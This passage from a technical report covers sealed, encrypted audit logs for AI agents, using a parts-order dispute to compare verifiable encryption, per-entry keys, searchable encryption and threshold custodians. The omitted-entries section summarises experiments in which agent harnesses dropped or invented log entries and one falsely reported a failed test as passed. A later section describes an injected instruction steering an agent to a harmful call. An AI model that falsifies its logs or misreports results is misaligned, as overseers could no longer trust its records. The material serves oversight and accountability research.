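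This covers everything the adjudicator would check, but it takes a lot of computation and can produce large proofs. Takahashi and Zaverucha estimate that proving only an ElGamal encryption in a system called Spartan would take tens of seconds and over 100 KB. They estimate that a proof about one SHA-256 hash would take 100 to 200 KB in Limbo, which uses a technique called MPC-in-the-head and relies on hash functions, so it should resist attacks by quantum computers. Systems such as Groth16 shrink proofs to about 200 bytes, which anyone can check in milliseconds, but they need a trusted setup, and a quantum computer could forge their proofs.

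| Method | What the custodians are sure to recover | Proof | Ciphertext to keep | Time to prove / check | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | The x behind y = g^x | 14.8 KB | 4.2 KB | 8 / 5 ms | No |
| Camenisch and Shoup | The same, in Paillier-type groups | Not measured | Larger than in the next row (estimate) | Slower than in the next row (estimate) | No |
| In the head, exponents | The x behind y = g^x | 4.3 KB | 1.3 KB | 101 / 101 ms | No |
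| In the head, AES with Kyber | The AES key behind one known block | 21.9 KB | 12.9 KB | 67 / 66 ms | Yes |
| Spartan with ElGamal | A value with any stated property | Over 100 KB (estimate) | Not stated | Tens of seconds to prove (estimate) | No |

Takahashi and Zaverucha took the measurements on a 3.6 GHz Intel processor, and other settings trade proof size against speed. A quantum computer could compute x from y, so the exponent methods fail against one however the operator encrypts x. For the buyer and supplier's 1,000 entries, AES proofs over two blocks would total up to 44 MB and take a little over two minutes to produce. The verifier can discard each proof after checking it.

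The operator can also avoid the large proof by publishing a hash of the record's ciphertext, together with y, as its commitment instead of H(record, salt). These two values determine a single plaintext, which the data key derived from x recovers from the ciphertext, so the small proof about x is enough. The buyer could still encrypt noise from the beginning, but it could also have committed to noise under the original scheme.

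In *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025), a server selling data proves that its ciphertexts contain the committed data and that the decryption key matches a published value. *Northstar* (2026) describes a commitment from which the holder of a secret key can extract the committed value, so there is no separate ciphertext that might not match the commitment. Extraction works only if the commitment is well-formed, which the operator would still have to prove.

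Other researchers work on publicly verifiable secret sharing, in which an operator sends each custodian an encrypted share of a secret and anyone can check the shares. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) keep the resources needed to distribute and check shares constant as the number of recipients grows. *Practical Post-Quantum Secure Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Kate, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that resists attacks by quantum computers and avoids resource-intensive zero-knowledge proofs. The code package *verifiable_encryption* (Lib.rs, 2024) adapts Takahashi and Zaverucha's exponent method to values inside a commitment, but its only release is labelled "unstable".

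### One ciphertext, two messages

A commitment to the ciphertext alone would not prove which record it holds, because one ciphertext can decrypt to two different records under two keys. Ordinary authenticated encryption adds a tag to each ciphertext, and the recipient rejects any message whose tag does not fit. This stops anyone without the key from altering a message undetected, but a sender can still choose two keys and build a ciphertext whose tag fits under both.

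AES-GCM, the most common scheme of this kind, computes its tag with a polynomial. A simplified version for a ciphertext of two blocks, c₁ and c₂, is

tag = c₁·h² + c₂·h + s (mod 11),

where h and s depend on the key. Suppose key A gives h = 2 and s = 3, and key B gives h = 3 and s = 5. The sender fixes c₁ = 1 and looks for a c₂ that makes the two tags equal. This is one linear equation with one unknown, and the solution is c₂ = 4. Under key A, the tag is 4 + 8 + 3 = 15, which leaves 4. Under key B, it is 9 + 12 + 5 = 26, which also leaves 4. Both keys accept the ciphertext (1, 4), but they decrypt it to different messages. The sender cannot choose both messages freely, but many file formats have room for bytes that the reader ignores, and the sender can put the unwanted parts there.

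Facebook faced this problem with abuse reports in its encrypted chats. It used message franking, which lets a recipient prove to Facebook what a sender wrote. The sender's app computes a keyed hash of the message with a fresh key, puts that key inside the encrypted message, and sends the hash alongside. Facebook cannot read the message, but it adds its own tag to the hash and the details of the conversation. To report abuse, the recipient reveals the message and the fresh key, and Facebook recomputes the hash and the tag. The keyed hash is a commitment like C = H(record, salt), with the fresh key as the salt.

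In 2017, Paul Grubbs, Jiahui Lu and Thomas Ristenpart formally defined encryption that commits the sender to one message. A year later, Yevgeniy Dodis, Grubbs, Ristenpart and Joanne Woodage found that Facebook encrypted attachments with plain AES-GCM. They built one ciphertext that decrypted to a harmless picture under one key and an abusive picture under another, and sent it twice, once with each key. When the recipient reported the abuse, Facebook's system treated the second attachment as a duplicate and left it out of the report. Facebook fixed the flaw after the researchers disclosed it.

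An operator could use the same trick on a log that commits only to ciphertexts. The buyer could give the custodians a key that decrypts the record to 400, keep another that decrypts it to 4,000, and decide during the dispute which one to call genuine. Key-committing encryption prevents this by binding the ciphertext to one key. The published y also fixes the key, as does the hash of the data key that senders can attach in F3B, the transaction system from the previous section. The original commitment H(record, salt) also exposes the trick, because only one of the two decrypted records can match it.

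### Omitted and false entries

None of these methods shows that a record is true. The buyer's agent may have placed an order that never reached the log, or the log may contain an approval that nobody gave.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls and usually also write the log. In the tests, one harness was made to leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28. Gaps also appeared without any interference. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the widely used SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the calls nor its refusal. With one model, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 logs had gaps of this or a similar kind, and nothing in those logs revealed them.

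Careful reading does not reliably reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked three AI models whether anyone had tampered with the logs. Two models flagged 49% of the altered logs. The third flagged 85%, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a logging package by Brian Kuan, who plans to fund it by selling a witness service that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash in the chain. Like anchoring, this service would expose later deletions but not actions that the operator never logged.

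Zhao proves that sealing cannot close this gap. Suppose the buyer claims that a manager approved every order above 1,000 units in March, and its log shows two such orders, both approved. Those may have been the only two, or the agent may have placed a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third order and "contradicted" would be wrong if there was not, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". The same argument applies to any log written only by the party under audit. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not change this, because they cover only the entries that the party submits. Zhao's model assumes that the party never invents entries, so the result holds even if the party only omits them.

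Disproving the claim is easier. One authenticated order without approval is enough, as long as an independent party keeps the approval log and the log is complete for the period.

Supporting the claim requires someone other than the agent to record the actions. Zhao recommends sending important actions through a gateway that the agent does not control, then comparing the gateway's log with the agent's. An action that appears only in the gateway's log suggests that the agent left it out, and one that appears only in the agent's log suggests that the agent made it up. This works only if no action can bypass the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in an enclave to make bypassing harder, but they have not built this.

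Dai and colleagues built a second log that recorded all traffic between harness and model, the processes started and the files changed. Comparing it with the harness's own log exposed all 28 falsified runs. One test caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers extended their list of exceptions. A later test, with the rules fixed beforehand, caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In another experiment, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed and logged the same false result. The recorded traffic then contained the false result too, and only the exit code of the test process exposed it. No task lasted more than seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to agents that run for days. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a log that an outsider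 can check without trusting the framework.

In the order dispute, the supplier is an obvious second writer because every order has to reach it. The buyer cannot delete the supplier's entry, but the supplier has money at stake and could invent one. If the buyer's agent signs each order and the supplier's agent signs a receipt that repeats the quantity, each firm holds evidence that the other cannot easily disown. The company that provides the buyer's model may also have a copy of the order request the model generated. Dai and colleagues retrieved their provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched their own log byte for byte.

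## How can only the disputed entries be found and opened?

Opening only the three disputed entries requires a separate key for every entry and a way to identify those three while all 1,000 are still unreadable.

### One key per entry

Separate keys for log entries go back at least to Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, who wanted a log to stay secret even if an attacker later captured the machine that wrote it. The machine starts with a secret A₀, which a trusted computer elsewhere also holds. For entry j, of type W_j, it computes

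K_j = H("Encryption Key", W_j, A_j)

A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash", A_j).

The logging machine encrypts entry j with K_j, a key derived from the secret value A_j, then deletes both. An intruder who arrives after entry 600 finds only A₆₀₁ and would have to reverse the hash function to read earlier entries. The trusted computer can recompute every key from A₀. In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, a reviewer sends it the numbers and types of the entries she wants, and it returns a key for each one she is allowed to read. If she misstates a type to get around a restriction, the key she receives will not decrypt the entry, because the original key was a hash that included the true type.

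The Flight Recorder derives its keys in two steps. It uses HKDF, a standard function that turns one secret into many keys, none of which reveals the secret or the other keys:

K_t = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event i).

The buyer gives the auditor three event keys, one for each disputed entry. For each key, the auditor also needs the encrypted entry, an inclusion proof and the event record, which is short, unencrypted and contains a hash of the entry's contents. In an epoch of 100 events, the proof is seven hashes long. The auditor decrypts the entry and checks its contents against the hash in the event record. She then recomputes the path from the event record to the epoch's root on the blockchain.

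One of the seven hashes is the fingerprint of a neighbouring event record. If the operator did not salt the contents hash inside that record, the auditor could use the fingerprint to test guesses about an unopened entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit, which is that anyone who obtains the epoch key K_t, for example by subpoena, can derive all 100 event keys in that epoch. At 1,000 actions a month, an epoch covers about three days, so a court that ordered the buyer to hand over one epoch key would expose 97 or more unrelated entries. Deleting a single event key does not erase its entry, because the operator can derive the key again from K_t.

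With custodians, epoch keys are unnecessary, because the operator generates every data key at random and can then delete its own copy. This requires more threshold operations than encrypting only the ten epoch keys to the custodians. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that three custodians take part and the disputed entries fall in one epoch.

| | A random data key per entry | An epoch key per 100 entries |
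|---|---|---|
| Threshold encryptions to seal the month | 1,000 | 10 |
| Decryption shares to open the three entries | 9 | 3 |
| Entries the adjudicator can then read | 3 | 100 |
| Decryption shares to open the whole month | 3,000 | 30 |

At the TDH2 speeds that Malkhi and Szalachowski measured, the epoch keys would save about 0.3 seconds of sealing time over the month and under 3 milliseconds of the custodians' computing time in the dispute. These savings are too small to justify exposing 97 entries.

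### Opening a continuous range

Some disputes concern everything an agent did in a certain period. Davis, Monrose and Reiter (2004), in *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs*, criticise the 1998 design for requiring one key per entry in such cases. Kelsey and Schneier (1999), in *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs*, reduced the amount of data the parties have to exchange. Davis, Monrose and Reiter describe this newer design as a tree of keys in which any key yields all the keys below it.

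*TimeCrypt* (Burkhalter, Hithnawi and colleagues, 2018) uses such a tree to encrypt streams of measurements. The top node is a random seed. A node with value x has two children, H(0 ∥ x) and H(1 ∥ x), and the values at the bottom are the encryption keys. Someone given one node three levels above the bottom can compute the eight consecutive keys below it, such as k₀ to k₇. She cannot compute the node's parent or sibling, so she cannot read anything outside that range. In an example from *Droplet* (2018), sharing two separate periods, 0 to 3 and 6 to 7, takes two nodes.

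If the adjudicator needs entries 400 to 439, counting from zero, three nodes cover them exactly: one for 400 to 415, one for 416 to 431 and one for 432 to 439. In a tree with 1,024 keys, no range needs more than 18 nodes.

In TimeCrypt, the data's owner gives out the nodes. Custodians cannot easily do the same from an encrypted seed, because they would first have to decrypt the seed, which opens every entry. The operator could instead encrypt every node to them separately. That takes about 2,000 threshold encryptions for the month rather than 1,000, but opening the 40 entries then takes nine decryption shares rather than 120. The operator can also limit how much a single opening exposes by deleting the upper levels of the tree without encrypting them to anyone.

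### Finding entries by keyword

Finding the entry in the order dispute takes little searching, because the Flight Recorder leaves each entry's time and tool name unencrypted and the supplier knows when the order arrived. The supplier's confirmation also contains the hash of the buyer's order entry, which identifies that entry exactly. But a regulator who wants every order that a certain manager approved has neither a time nor a hash to search by.

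Waters, Balfanz and colleagues (2004), in *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, solve this with encrypted keyword tags. They use identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key, and an authority with a master secret can compute the matching private key. Their prototype logs database queries. Applied to the buyer's log, a search for the manager would go as follows:

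1. The operator encrypts an entry with a fresh data key and lists its keywords, such as "tool: place order" and "approver: Smith".
2. For each keyword, it encrypts a fixed marker followed by the data key, using the keyword as the public key. The results are the entry's tags.
3. The regulator asks the authority for the search key for "approver: Smith".
4. If the authority agrees, it computes that search key from the master secret.
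5. The regulator tries the search key on every tag in the log. A matching tag decrypts to the marker and the data key, and any other tag gives gibberish.
6. She decrypts the matching entries with their data keys.

The tags do not reveal their keywords, and nobody without a search key can tell whether two entries share a keyword. The regulator's key for Smith does not help her compute a key for anyone else.

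The mathematics relies on a pairing, a function e that turns multiplication of its inputs into multiplication of exponents. A toy version is e(a, b) = 2^(a·b) mod 23, with inputs modulo 11. Let the master secret be 7 and the public base value be 1, so that the authority publishes 7 · 1 = 7. Suppose "approver: Smith" hashes to 4. The operator draws r = 3, publishes 3 · 1 = 3 and masks the tag's contents with

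e(4, 7)^3 = 18^3 = 13 (mod 23).

The search key is the master secret times the hashed keyword, 7 · 4 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. The regulator combines it with the published 3 and gets the same mask:

e(6, 3) = 2^18 = 13 (mod 23).

In the toy example, anyone can read the master secret from the published 7. Real schemes use points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret from a published point.

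Waters and colleagues give the master secret to one escrow agent, but custodians could split it with Shamir's method. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 3, 5 and 2 from the earlier example. Each multiplies the hashed keyword, 4, by their share modulo 11, which gives 1, 9 and 8. The usual formula for combining shares then gives 3·1 − 3·9 + 1·8 = −16, or 6 modulo 11. This is the search key, and the custodians have computed it without rebuilding the master secret.

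On a 2.8 GHz Pentium IV, testing one entry took 81 milliseconds. The regulator would need 81 seconds to search the month's log, but over 22 hours to search a million entries. Waters and colleagues propose a faster variant with one index for each block of entries, but the lengths of the encrypted index entries can reveal how often keywords occur in the block.

The basic scheme has two drawbacks for sealed records. A search key opens every match at once, before anyone knows how many there are. It also has no time limit, so a key issued for Smith's March approvals also opens those from April. To solve the first problem, Waters and colleagues describe a version in which the tags contain only the marker, and the searcher must return to the escrow agent to decrypt the entries she has found. If custodians replaced the agent, they could check the number and dates of the matches before opening any.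 To solve the second, the operator can add the month to each keyword, and the custodians then issue a separate search key for each month.

Keywords also need labels, which Waters and colleagues use to separate queries that Alice Smith made from queries that mention her. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared plain text search with search by field on readable, synthetic logs. A plain text search for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search on the right field returned just that entry. In a sealed log, the plain text search would have opened 78 irrelevant entries.

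### Showing that no match is missing

A searcher who finds two of the three disputed entries has no obvious way to tell that the server withheld the third. Davis and colleagues address this by chaining together all entries that share a keyword.

For each of its keywords, an entry contains an encrypted pointer to the previous entry with that keyword. The pointer holds h, the hash of that previous entry's full contents. At the end of each period, the server writes a signed record with the latest pointer for every keyword used in that period, then deletes the signing key. The log's owner gives the investigator the search key, the keys for the permitted periods and the public key for checking the last signature. She starts from the last signed record and follows the pointers backwards. To open each matching entry, she requests it from the server by sending a hash of h, decrypts it with h as the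 key and checks that the decrypted contents hash to h. If the server has removed or altered a matching entry, she reaches a pointer that she cannot follow, and the search ends with a report of tampering. If no entries match, her key cannot decrypt any pointer in the signed records for the whole period.

She follows pointers instead of testing every entry, so finding a rare keyword takes little computation. On synthetic logs of 30,000 entries, searching for a keyword that occurred in under 1% of entries took about one fortieth as many identity-based decryptions as the indexed version of Waters and colleagues' scheme.

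The guarantee covers only periods that ended before an attacker took over the server. Davis and colleagues assume that the server logs honestly until then, which suits a company worried about hackers. In the order dispute, however, the buyer may have been dishonest from the first entry. It could tag the amendment with the wrong order number, and the chain of pointers would then skip the amendment without showing a gap.

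For a log of 1,000 entries, the searcher can fetch all of them, use the sequence numbers and published roots to check that the set is complete, and test every tag herself. The storage service then can't withhold a match, but she still can't detect wrong tags. The operator could use the general proof systems from the previous section to prove that each tag matches a field of the sealed record, though a proof about pairings would probably take even more computation than the estimates given there. Comparing the two firms' logs, as for omitted entries, would take less computation.

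### What a search reveals to the server

The regulator in the example downloads the log and searches it herself, so the storage service does not learn what she found. In most searchable encryption, the server searches without learning the keyword. For large archives, this is much faster than downloading everything, but the server sees which entries it returns. Lambregts (2022) sorts the leakage into access patterns (which entries match), search patterns (whether two searches used the same keyword) and volume patterns (how much data comes back).

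An attacker combines these patterns with outside knowledge. Suppose the storage service knows from the trade press that the buyer placed 37 orders with one supplier last year. A search that returns 37 entries is probably for that supplier's name. If another search returns 12 of the same entries, its keyword must often appear with the supplier's name, which narrows down what the keyword could be.

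*Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption* (Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu, 2012) started this line of attack by showing on a real dataset that access patterns can disclose a significant amount of confidential information. The attacker must know roughly how often pairs of keywords occur together. In 2015, David Cash and colleagues showed that a server that already knows most of the documents can identify many keywords from the number of matches alone. How well such attacks work therefore depends heavily on what the attacker knows beforehand. *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (2020) classifies them partly by this prior knowledge, and notes that researchers have extended them to oblivious RAM, a technique that hides which stored items a user reads but does not by itself hide how many are returned.

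Islam and colleagues add noise to the results as a defence, which makes their attack significantly harder. Shang, Oya and colleagues (2021), in *Obfuscated Access and Search Patterns in Searchable Encryption*, disguise both which entries match and whether a keyword has been searched for before. Methods that hide access patterns completely, such as oblivious RAM, have more overhead.

These attacks threaten an archive that people search every day more than a sealed log, which people may search only a handful of times in its lifetime. If the log is small enough, the searcher can avoid the attacks altogether by downloading all of it.

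### What the log reveals without a search

Exposing metadata is harder to avoid, because anyone who can read the event records can always see it. A competitor could tell from tool names and timestamps alone that the buyer's agent asked for 40 quotes in one morning, placed an order at 14:02 and amended it an hour later.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave the recorder's identity unencrypted. Oswal's system passes on selected parts of an action's parameters so that policies can use them. He notes that a series of email domains reveals whom a company deals with, even though a domain does not name the recipient. He also notes that the name of an outside service can be secret, as when an agent calls a specialist medical service. Oswal has no remedy for this, because a rule about which services an agent may call cannot work without the service's name.

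His first attempt to remove identifiers from file paths also failed. The software replaced path segments that looked like identifiers, such as plain numbers, but missed "patient-record-778812" because the number was part of a longer name. A test that searched the whole output for the original value found the error. The system now drops the last part of every path, so policies can no longer depend on a file's name or type.

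An entry's size can also reveal information about its contents. Oswal's ledger records the exact length of the parameters as text, so an order for 4,000 units is one byte longer than an order for 400. A competitor who knows the rest of the order could tell the two apart. The Flight Recorder's number format uses three bytes for either quantity, but a supplier's name or a manager's comment would still vary in length. The operator can pad all entries to a few standard sizes before encrypting them. The operator can also round the published times to the day, but then the supplier can no longer find the order by its time and needs a hash or a keyword.

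### When too little is open

Suppose the buyer's agent ordered 4,000 units, the supplier confirmed, and an hour later the agent amended the order to 400. If the supplier asks only for the order and its confirmation, the adjudicator reads two authentic entries that agree on 4,000. Every cryptographic check passes, and the supplier wins a case it should lose. The buyer can prevent this by asking for the amendment, if it hears of the supplier's request in time and remembers that the order was amended. A regulator or an injured outsider who relies on the same two entries may have nobody to tell them about the amendment.

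Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that harm from agents usually comes from a sequence of actions. In one of their scenarios, a retrieved document contains a malicious instruction, which passes through several steps before the agent makes a harmful call. If the supplier's quote had contained such an instruction, the order entry would show only that the agent proposed 4,000 units and the system carried out the proposal. The cause would be in an earlier entry that is still sealed.

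The adjudicator can follow an opened entry's provenance fields to earlier entries and ask for those next. These links only lead backwards, so she can get from the order to the quote but not to the order's later amendment. To find later changes, she needs a search key for the order number. Whoever sets the scope of an opening could therefore make a request for any entry cover every entry with the same order number. In the order case, this would still leave 997 entries sealed.

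## Who should hold the key shares, and how many must agree?

Under a t-of-n threshold, such as the 3-of-5 rule in the order case, t dishonest custodians can read every record in secret, while n − t + 1 absent or unwilling custodians can block every opening. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of custodians, raising t makes secret reading harder but blocking easier.

### Collusion against failure to open

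Suppose each custodian independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt while the records are sealed and a 5% chance of being unavailable when a dispute arises. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the records can be read secretly only if all three custodians are corrupt, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But one unavailable custodian is enough to prevent an opening, and the chance that at least one is unavailable is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had this problem in its 2025 election, when one of three trustees lost a key.

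With a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of at least three corrupt custodians is

10 · 0.05³ · 0.95² + 5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.116%,

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four custodians out of five. Three absences also block an opening, so the chance of failure is the same.

| Rule | Secret reading possible | Opening fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
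| 2-of-5 | 2.26% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.116% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.26% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 8-of-9 | under 0.0001% | 7.1% |

Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 makes both failures about six times less likely but requires two more custodians. The results depend heavily on the assumed rates. If those rates are 10% instead of 5%, both 3-of-5 figures rise to 0.86%. The available evidence on custodians consists of individual incidents, from which we can learn how custodians fail but not how often.

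A corrupt custodian may also refuse to help with a justified opening. If all corrupt custodians refuse, each custodian has a 9.75% chance of being unable or unwilling to help, and a 3-of-5 opening fails 0.80% of the time. drand's *Security Model*, written for a network that jointly produces random numbers, describes an attacker who knocks half the servers offline and controls one of the rest, which then holds the last piece needed. In the order case, two absences would be enough, because the other three custodians would all have to agree and any of them could demand payment.

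Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019), in *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, put a price on both blocking and collusion. In their lottery example, 250 participants each deposit 10,000 units of money, and 226 must cooperate to draw the winner. Blocking the draw takes 25 refusals and costs 250,000 in lost deposits. Under their penalty rules, collusion doesn't pay unless one entity controls at least 113 participants, which would require deposits of 1.13 million.

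For sealed records, the rewards for blocking an opening and for collusion differ in size. If the disputed part costs €20, the 3,600 units in dispute are worth €72,000, so the buyer could pay three custodians up to €24,000 each to refuse and be no worse off than if it lost. Someone who buys three key shares can read all 1,000 entries and the records of every other client that uses the same public key. Each new client therefore raises the reward for collusion, but not the reward for blocking a single dispute. A custodian service with many clients could set the threshold above the middle or generate a separate key for each group of clients.

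### Thresholds in use

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the key that signs the top level of the domain name system. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers for routine signing. Five of seven other people must combine their shares to use the key that protects the backups. Officers and share holders must come from separate organisations with no ties to the operator. Share holders must also prove once a year that they still have their shares.

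The policy does not explain the choice of three or five. Availability probably matters more for routine signing, which must happen before the existing signatures expire, than for recovery, which is needed only if the hardware fails. With the 5% rates, 3-of-7 gives a 0.38% chance of collusion and a 0.0006% chance of failure, and with 5-of-7 the two figures are swapped.

The officers' threshold is also weaker than it looks. They hold physical keys to safe deposit boxes in the operator's own facilities, and the boxes contain the cards that activate the signing hardware. All the cards have the same PIN, which is printed in the policy. If too few officers can attend, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill the boxes open and film themselves doing it. This makes sense for a signing key, because people can detect misuse and correct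 it by replacing the key. A sealed record cannot be made secret again once opened, so its custodians should keep their key shares on their own premises rather than in the operator's facilities.

The League of Entropy, which drand describes as a coalition of 15 independent organisations, runs drand's servers and requires the threshold to exceed half of them. Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset, long live quicknet* announced a cut from 11 of 21 to 8 of 14 for a network that the League was retiring. Both thresholds are the smallest possible majorities. The threshold of 12 in drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020), a plan to expand from 18 servers to 22, is also a bare majority. The first attempt at that expansion failed because of a bug. A bare majority keeps the number of servers needed to collude as close as possible to the number needed to block.

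| System | Needed to act | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Internet root key, routine signing | 3 of 7 | 5 |
| Internet root key, backup recovery | 5 of 7 | 3 |
| League of Entropy | 11 of 21 | 11 |
| League of Entropy, network being retired | 8 of 14 | 7 |
| Ronin, before its 2022 theft | 5 of 9 | 5 |
| Ronin, as announced afterwards | 8 of 9 | 2 |

### When custodians fail together

Ronin is a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. In 2022, moving money out of it required signatures from five of nine validators, the servers that approve transactions. If each validator had independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of five being corrupt would have been 0.003%. But Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine and could also sign for a fifth. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users, had allowed Sky Mavis to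 sign transactions on its behalf during a surge in traffic in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March, attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that access to obtain all five signatures.

The attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*, a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. A custodian secretly reading a record would be harder to detect than this theft, because no money would be missing from the accounts and the record would be unchanged.

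Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis would raise the threshold to eight of nine validators. If the company had kept its four validators, an outage at Sky Mavis would have stopped every withdrawal under the new threshold. The company also began adding validators, aiming for 21 within three months.

Multichain, a service for moving money between blockchains, split its keys into shares, but Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that all the servers holding those shares ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. By the company's account, Chinese police detained him in May 2023 and confiscated his devices. The team could no longer reach the servers, and in July somebody moved about $125 million out of Multichain's wallets. According to DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested*, Multichain did not say whether the police or a thief had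 moved the money. Relying on one person had exposed the company both to losing access to its keys and to someone else using them. Mikko Ohtamaa, a researcher quoted in the article, argued that audits should cover the legal entities behind the keys as well as the code.

Custodians with separate owners can still run the same software. McClurg (2025) describes a flaw in *drand v2.0 postmortem* that arrived with version 2 in June 2024 and remained until a League member reported it the following February. McClurg rates its potential impact as very high, but says an attack would have been obvious and that none occurred on a major installation. Custodians who share software can also go offline together. drand's *testnet ceremony post mortem* (2024) describes connection errors that spread through a test network as operators installed an update, until too few servers could reach each other to meet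 the threshold.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of one event that compromises every custodian. The chance of secret reading under 3-of-5 is then

0.01 + 0.99 · 0.00116 = 1.11%,

almost ten times the earlier figure. Moving to 5-of-9 lowers it only to 1.00%. Four more custodians would therefore achieve much less than removing the common cause.

The two firms can check how independent a group is by listing each custodian's owner, cloud provider, software, country and main source of income. For each of these categories, they then find the smallest number of entries, such as owners or countries, that together cover t custodians. The lowest of these numbers measures the group's resistance to collusion. For Ronin, the number was five by name, two by owner and one by actual signing access. Repeating the count with n − t + 1 instead of t measures the group's resistance to blocking.

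If two of the five custodians in the order case have the same owner, secret reading requires either that owner and one other custodian, or all three of the others. The probability is

0.05 · (1 − 0.95³) + 0.95 · 0.05³ = 0.725%,

exactly the figure for 2-of-3. If three have the same owner, the probability is 5%, as with a single custodian. So no more than two of the five should share anything on the list, which means at least three cloud providers, three countries and three versions of the software written by different teams. The software is likely to be the hardest part, since few organisations will write their own.

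### Candidates for the order case

A custodian's incentives matter as much as its independence.

| Custodian | Gain from opening | Gain from refusing | Position if offered a bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's nominee | Evidence for its firm, perhaps the other firm's secrets | Keeps damaging evidence from the adjudicator | Needs no bribe to favour its own firm |
| Arbitration body | Fees, if the case comes to it | Little, since the case may collapse | Risks future cases from both sides |
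| Auditor | A fee | Keeps a client satisfied | Risks its licence and other clients |
| Regulator | Evidence for its own investigations | Saves staff time and avoids blame | Officials risk prison; pressure from superiors is likelier |
| Civil-society group | Publicity for its cause | Avoids legal costs | A donation could exceed its budget, but exposure could finish it |
| Paid network node | A fee for each opening | Can hold out for more money | Risks only its deposit and future fees, perhaps anonymously |

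Giving each firm a nominee adds no protection, although it looks fair. When the supplier asks for the order entry, its nominee will agree and the buyer's will refuse. The request then succeeds if two of the three neutral custodians agree, whether it is honest or the supplier is bribing people to read the log. In both cases, the chance of failure rises from 0.116% with five independent custodians to 0.725%, the same as for 2-of-3.

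A custodian who also requests openings weakens the threshold in a similar way. A regulator with a key share needs only two of the other four custodians to agree to an opening for its own investigation. The chance that at least two of those four are corrupt is 1.4%. An arbitration body that holds a share and also decides the dispute has the same advantage.

In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, Arun, Kate and colleagues consider who could be trusted to hold accusations of misconduct until enough people have accused the same person. Employees may not trust their own organisation to handle a complaint against a senior official with integrity. A commercial escrow may depend on its funders, and a government escrow may be open to pressure from senior people in the police and the courts. Arun and colleagues therefore divide the task among parties from different administrative,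 political and geographic domains, so that no single adversary is likely to compromise a majority of them. Their prototype ran on up to nine servers, in locations from Virginia to Mumbai, all rented from Amazon. This setup was adequate for measuring speed, but a real service that copied it would hold every share on one cloud provider's machines.

When the custodians are paid network nodes, one person may register several, so it can be hard to tell how many separate custodians there are. Yakira and colleagues therefore distinguish participants from the entities behind them. Stengele and colleagues, whose council relies on rewards and deposits, suggest that selecting members at random might help.

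For a parts order, a workable set of five custodians might be two arbitration bodies in different countries, two audit firms that work for neither company, and one node operator that both companies know by name. The arbitration body that hears the case should leave the opening to the other four. Audit firms in particular need periodic rechecking, because one that takes on the buyer as a client becomes, in effect, the buyer's nominee. A regulator and a civil-society group would make more sense as custodians for agents that decide on credit or job applications than for a parts order, because the people those decisions harm have no part in choosing the custodians.

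### Rules beyond a plain threshold

A contract could instead require one custodian from the buyer's side, one from the supplier's side and one neutral. Splitting the key this way takes only addition. For the toy private key 7, the buyer's side gets 4, the supplier's side gets 9 and the neutral gets 5, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. To open the toy ciphertext (8, 16), each custodian raises 8 to the power of its own number, which gives 2, 9 and 16 modulo 23. Their product modulo 23 is 12, the same mask as before. If a side has two nominees, both get the same number, and either can act for that side.

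With two nominees on each side and two neutrals, independent 5% risks would give a 0.093% chance of secret reading and a 0.75% chance of failure. The failure figure does not hold in a real dispute, because a buyer that expects to lose will tell both its nominees to refuse. The rule therefore gives the operator back the veto that sealing was meant to remove. The contract could presume against a firm that refuses, but this would have the same drawbacks as a presumption about records that do not open.

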